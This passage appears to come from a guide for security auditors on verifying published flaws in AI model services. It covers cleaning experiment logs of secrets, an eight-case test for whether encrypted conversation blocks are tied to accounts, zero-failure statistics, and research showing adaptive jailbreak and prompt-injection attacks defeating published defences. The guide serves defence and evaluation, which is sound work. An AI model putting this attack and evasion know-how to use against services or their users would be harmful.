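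The finder must remove encrypted fields even though they look meaningless, as the passwords recovered from public agent sessions showed. This applies to any field the finder cannot read, even after the provider has fixed the known attack, because someone may find another. If readers need to see that two requests carried the same encrypted block, the finder can replace each block with its SHA-256 hash, which reveals nothing useful because nobody can guess the block. The finder should also leave out a block's length unless the analysis needs it, since Green showed that it can reveal how long the model had been thinking.

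Hashing does not protect personal data such as telephone numbers and e-mail addresses, because an attacker can guess them. It is safer to replace each person's details with an arbitrary label such as "person 1", use that label throughout, and destroy the list linking labels to names once nobody needs it. During anonymous review, the finder should also replace request identifiers and account names that could identify the authors.

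All of this has to happen before the first upload, because archives such as Zenodo keep earlier versions so that readers can find the files a paper originally cited, as USENIX Security notes. A code repository keeps deleted files in its history, so the finder should upload a fresh copy without that history and revoke every access key used in the experiments, including those the script removed.

The finder should test the cleaning script by adding an invented password and an invented patient's name to a copy of the raw logs, hiding one of them inside encoded text, and searching the cleaned version for both. Running the analysis on the cleaned logs should still give 20 successes in 20 attempts and none in the 20 controls. The finder should keep the raw logs in encrypted private storage in case the provider disputes the finding. If the finder published a hash of the raw logs in March, the cleaned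 logs won't match it, so the artifact should include the cleaning script and a second hash for the cleaned logs. The provider or a trusted third party can then check the raw logs against the original hash and run the script on them to see whether it produces the public version.

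## Checking a published claim and a provider's repair

A company that uses a model service may learn of a flaw in it from a paper published months earlier. The paper has an artifact, perhaps with badges, and the provider says it has fixed the problem. The company's security staff or an outside auditor must then decide whether anyone is still at risk.

### Four questions about a published flaw

The table separates four questions that are easy to confuse. Its evidence concerns the invented chat service that let one account load a conversation exported from another.

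| Question | Evidence in the example | What a badge contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the result occur? | The request logs of 3 March and the provider's confirmation | A "Results Reproduced" badge supports this, but for a repaired service it rests on the logs |
| Does it still occur? | A new test with two accounts | Nothing |
| Does it affect this deployment? | Whether the company's staff export conversations, and through which product | Nothing |
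| Is the cause gone? | The provider's account of the change, and tests of every route to the feature | At most, that the proposed repair works on the mock server |

A badge therefore helps answer only the first question. The answers to the others can differ from one another. An attack may have stopped working while its cause remains, and a flaw that still exists may not matter to a company that has switched off the affected feature.

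### What changed when researchers reran published work

A reported success rate depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models and scored the answers in several ways. One method counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and by that measure translation-based jailbreaks succeeded 96.0% of the time. When a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English. The researchers did not check the judging model against human labels, so 2.7% may not be the true rate either. An auditor should read a sample of the recorded successes before paying for a rerun.

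Published success rates can be reproduced fairly closely when the scoring stays the same. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write working code for 30 published jailbreaks and tested each one under conditions close to those in its original paper. The new success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, with individual results ranging from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. The typical difference was 5.7 points in either direction, so an auditor who gets 64% where a paper reports 70% has found nothing unusual. The average looks slightly better than it should, because the researchers reworked an attack when it fell more than ten points short of the published rate but not when it exceeded that rate.

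Fang and colleagues also compared versions of five of the attacks rebuilt from the paper alone with versions rebuilt from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one complicated attack the difference was almost 49 percentage points. If the finder has withheld the code, an auditor's low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the provider has repaired the flaw.

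Whether a result still occurs, and whether it affects a particular deployment, depends on the exact model. *Chasing Shadows* reports 1,000 attempts, using 16 kinds of attack, to get a secret key out of each of several OpenAI models. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts and the January 2024 version in 16.11%, so a newer version is not always safer. The paper also describes rerunning a published detector of hateful posts whose original paper named its model only as GPT-4. The detector caught 82%, 62% or 41% of the hateful posts, depending on the GPT-4 version.

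The problem also affects open models run locally. Many people use compressed copies, which store the model's numbers with fewer bits. In the same study, one 8-bit copy of CodeLlama revealed the key in 14% of attempts, while another 8-bit copy from a different source did so in 63%. Of the 72 papers the researchers reviewed, 53 did not identify their models precisely enough for anyone to obtain the same version. An auditor with such a paper can test only the version the company uses, and should record its exact name and the date.

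### Eight cases for testing context binding

A regression test is a test that people repeat after every change to a system to check whether an old flaw has come back. A test for a flaw in context binding can be short.

Suppose a service gives customers a signed or encrypted block of conversation data, which their programs send back later. A tester opens two accounts, fills a conversation in the first with made-up data, and keeps the resulting block. The tester then sends back blocks like this one in all eight combinations of same or different session, account and model. "Same session" means the complete original conversation in its original order, with the original session number if the service uses one.

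The expected results depend on the provider's policy. The table shows two possible policies, both of which let customers switch models during a conversation.

| Case | Session | Account | Model | Blocks tied to the account | Blocks tied to the account and the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Same | Same | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | Same | Same | Different | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | Different | Same | Same | Accept | Reject |
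| 4 | Different | Same | Different | Accept | Reject |
| 5 | Same | Different | Same | Reject | Reject |
| 6 | Same | Different | Different | Reject | Reject |
| 7 | Different | Different | Same | Reject | Reject |
| 8 | Different | Different | Different | Reject | Reject |

The tester should get the policy in writing first. Otherwise they can't tell whether an acceptance in case 3 is a flaw or a feature for customers who branch their conversations. If the provider also ties blocks to one model, only case 1 should succeed.

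Case 1 is the positive control. If the service rejects it, the test script may be out of date or the block may have expired, so the tester can't conclude anything from the other rejections. The tester should run it first and last.

Cases 2, 3 and 5 each change one thing, so they show which check the service makes. Case 8 changes everything at once, so it is much less informative. In July 2026, for example, no other Claude model would use a block from Fable 5. Someone who moved such a block to another account and another model at once would have seen the attempt fail, and might have wrongly concluded that the service checked which account the block came from.

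Each case needs a fresh block, because a service that refuses to accept any block twice would otherwise reject the later cases simply for reusing one. The eight cases do not test this refusal, which is a separate protection from context binding. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) points out that it requires the server to keep a record of what it has already accepted.

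The tester also has to know how to recognize a rejection. An error message that names the block clearly shows one. If the service returns an ordinary answer, it may have used the block or silently discarded it, and Green found that replayed blocks usually had no visible effect even when the service accepted them. With exported conversations, the tester can ask for a random number, as the finder's script did. With encrypted reasoning, it is better to give the provider the request identifiers and ask what the server did than to try to make the model reveal its reasoning.

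Old blocks, issued before the repair, need a separate test. Panfilov and colleagues recommend a transition period in which the service accepts both old and new blocks. During that period, a new block could pass all eight cases while a stranger could still use an old one from a public log. The tester should therefore keep a few old blocks, ask when the period ends, and try them again after that date. Once the provider has retired the old keys, the service should reject an old block even in case 1.

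### How much a clean result shows

A server that compares two account numbers gives the same answer for the same input, so one rejection in case 5, with an accepted control before and after it, is strong evidence that this server makes the check. The remaining doubt is mostly about other servers and routes. A provider may introduce a check one region at a time, or add it to the API but not the mobile app, so a tester learns more from five attempts through five routes than from fifty through one.

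A model's behaviour varies between attempts, so one refusal is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to the open model Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their scoring methods counted a success. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, the judging model rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. That share may be too high, because the judge could have erred on any of the 100 answers. Llama 2 is also an old model. But repeated attempts still raise the chance of success. An attack that has a 1% chance of working each time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts.

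The rule of three gives a limit on the success rate after a test with no successes at all. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 60 trials and no successes, the upper bound is about 5% (4.9% without the approximation). Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. After a single refusal, the exact formula rules out only success rates above 95%.

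Even a 5% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who also tries 60 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor should therefore base the number of trials on an estimate of how many attempts an attacker could make. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success below about 10%, the auditor needs roughly 30 clean trials for each of those attempts, or 3,000 trials against an attacker with 100 attempts.

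The trials also have to be independent. If the service answers 60 identical requests from a cache, the auditor has run one trial. If the auditor sends 60 different requests once each, the bound applies to the average success rate across such requests, so a particular request might still succeed often.

### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three also assumes that later attempts will resemble those in the test. An attacker who sees one attempt fail can change the next one, and the bound then no longer applies. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) states this limit for its own negative result, which "bounds *these* attacks, not all attacks".

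The best evidence of how much this matters is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers used attacks from automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 people, choosing the method most likely to work against each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that mark or repeat the text a model should trust, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

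The researchers checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely fooled the scoring. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, which is reasonable for deciding whether a defence is sound but probably overstates the danger from a casual attacker.

Newer results show the same pattern, though less consistently. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested attacks on AI agents that browse the web. Against a defence called SnapGuard, ordinary attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time, and attacks adapted to it succeeded 80.6% of the time. Adaptation raised the success rate against another defence, DeAction, only from 70.4% to 74.1%, because the ordinary attacks already worked well. DeAction did much better on pages that ask an agent to grant permissions, where 43.3% of attacks succeeded, because it compares each proposed action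 with the user's task. An auditor should therefore look for results on the kind of task the company's agents perform.

A long run of tests without a failure can be especially misleading. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that made ten attempts per round to extract secrets from a model's instructions and revised its most successful attempts for the next round. Five defences that relied on the model to protect itself reached the study's critical level of leakage, in rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. An auditor who stopped the last of these tests after round 276 would have seen 2,760 attempts without a critical leak. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of critical leaks, but the rule assumes independent attempts, and this attacker was learning from earlier ones.

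A filter that blocked any answer containing text from the secret instructions had no leaks in 15,000 attempts. This result supports using fixed checks outside the model, but less strongly than it appears to, because the scoring, like the filter, searched for exact copies of the secret text and would have missed a leak in another form. The paper also recommends testing tools from Swept AI, where most of the researchers work.

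Before relying on a published defence, an auditor should find out whether its developers tested it against attacks adapted to it. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found several papers that lacked such tests. For context binding, adaptive testing mainly means testing every route, because an attacker cannot change the result of comparing two account numbers but can look for a route that lacks the comparison.

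### Telling a blocked script from a repaired design

By August 2026, the attack scripts that Panfilov and colleagues had used on encrypted reasoning blocks no longer worked, which the researchers attribute to changes by the providers. Several different kinds of change could have stopped the scripts from working, and the eight-case test can distinguish between some of them.

| What the provider changed | What happens to the published script | What the eight cases show for new blocks |
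|---|---|---|
| A filter recognises the script's wording | It fails | A second account can still use the first account's block |
| The provider trained its cheaper model to refuse such requests | It usually fails | A second account can still use the first account's block |
| The provider retired the old keys and did nothing else | It fails on old blocks only | A second account can still use the first account's block |
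| The service compares accounts | It fails on other people's blocks | The service rejects cases 5 to 8 |
| The service compares accounts and conversations | It fails when someone moves a block to another conversation | The service rejects cases 3 to 8 |

The first two changes are useful while the provider works on a better repair, but they don't fix the cause. A provider might also have suspended the researchers' accounts, so the script would fail for them but still work for everyone else. An auditor who runs only the old script cannot tell any of these situations from a complete repair.

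The eight cases cannot cover servers or products that the tester does not know about, so the auditor needs evidence from the provider for those. In the example of exported conversations, a sufficient statement could contain the following.

| Evidence | What the provider might write | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | "The server compares the owner named in the file with the account that loads it, and rejects the file if they differ" | Whether the provider changed the design or only blocked one attack |
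| Dates | "The check has run on all servers since 18:00 UTC on 25 March 2026" | Which test results come from before the repair, and whether its introduction is complete |
| Affected versions | "The flaw affected the website, the API and both mobile apps. The check also covers files exported before the repair" | Whether another product or an old file still provides a way in |
| Test results | "We ran all eight cases on each product on 26 March", with request identifiers and results | Whether the check works everywhere, and what an outsider should get by repeating the test |

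A provider can publish all of this without revealing its keys or source code. If it considers some details too sensitive to publish, it can show them to an auditor in confidence. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, similarly recommends that organisations keep their test configurations, timestamps, system identifiers, outputs and scoring records for authorised reviewers, so that verification does not depend on a developer's word alone. Verifying a repair should not depend on the provider's word alone either, because the provider has an interest in declaring the flaw closed.

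The public evidence on the encrypted reasoning blocks falls well short of this standard. Anthropic said it had begun building short-term mitigations, but its statement did not include affected versions or test results, so an auditor should treat the removal of the cause as unconfirmed.

Some flaws have no single cause that a provider can remove. Microsoft's researchers found that random padding, sending several tokens together and adding extra packets each weakened the Whisper Leak attack without stopping it. The attack's classifiers also improved with more training data, so an observer who collects more traffic may recover some of the lost accuracy. For a flaw like this, the auditor should ask for the attack's accuracy before and after the change. The auditor should also check that the testers retrained the classifier on traffic from the repaired service, because a classifier trained only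 on the old traffic would make the repair look better than it is.
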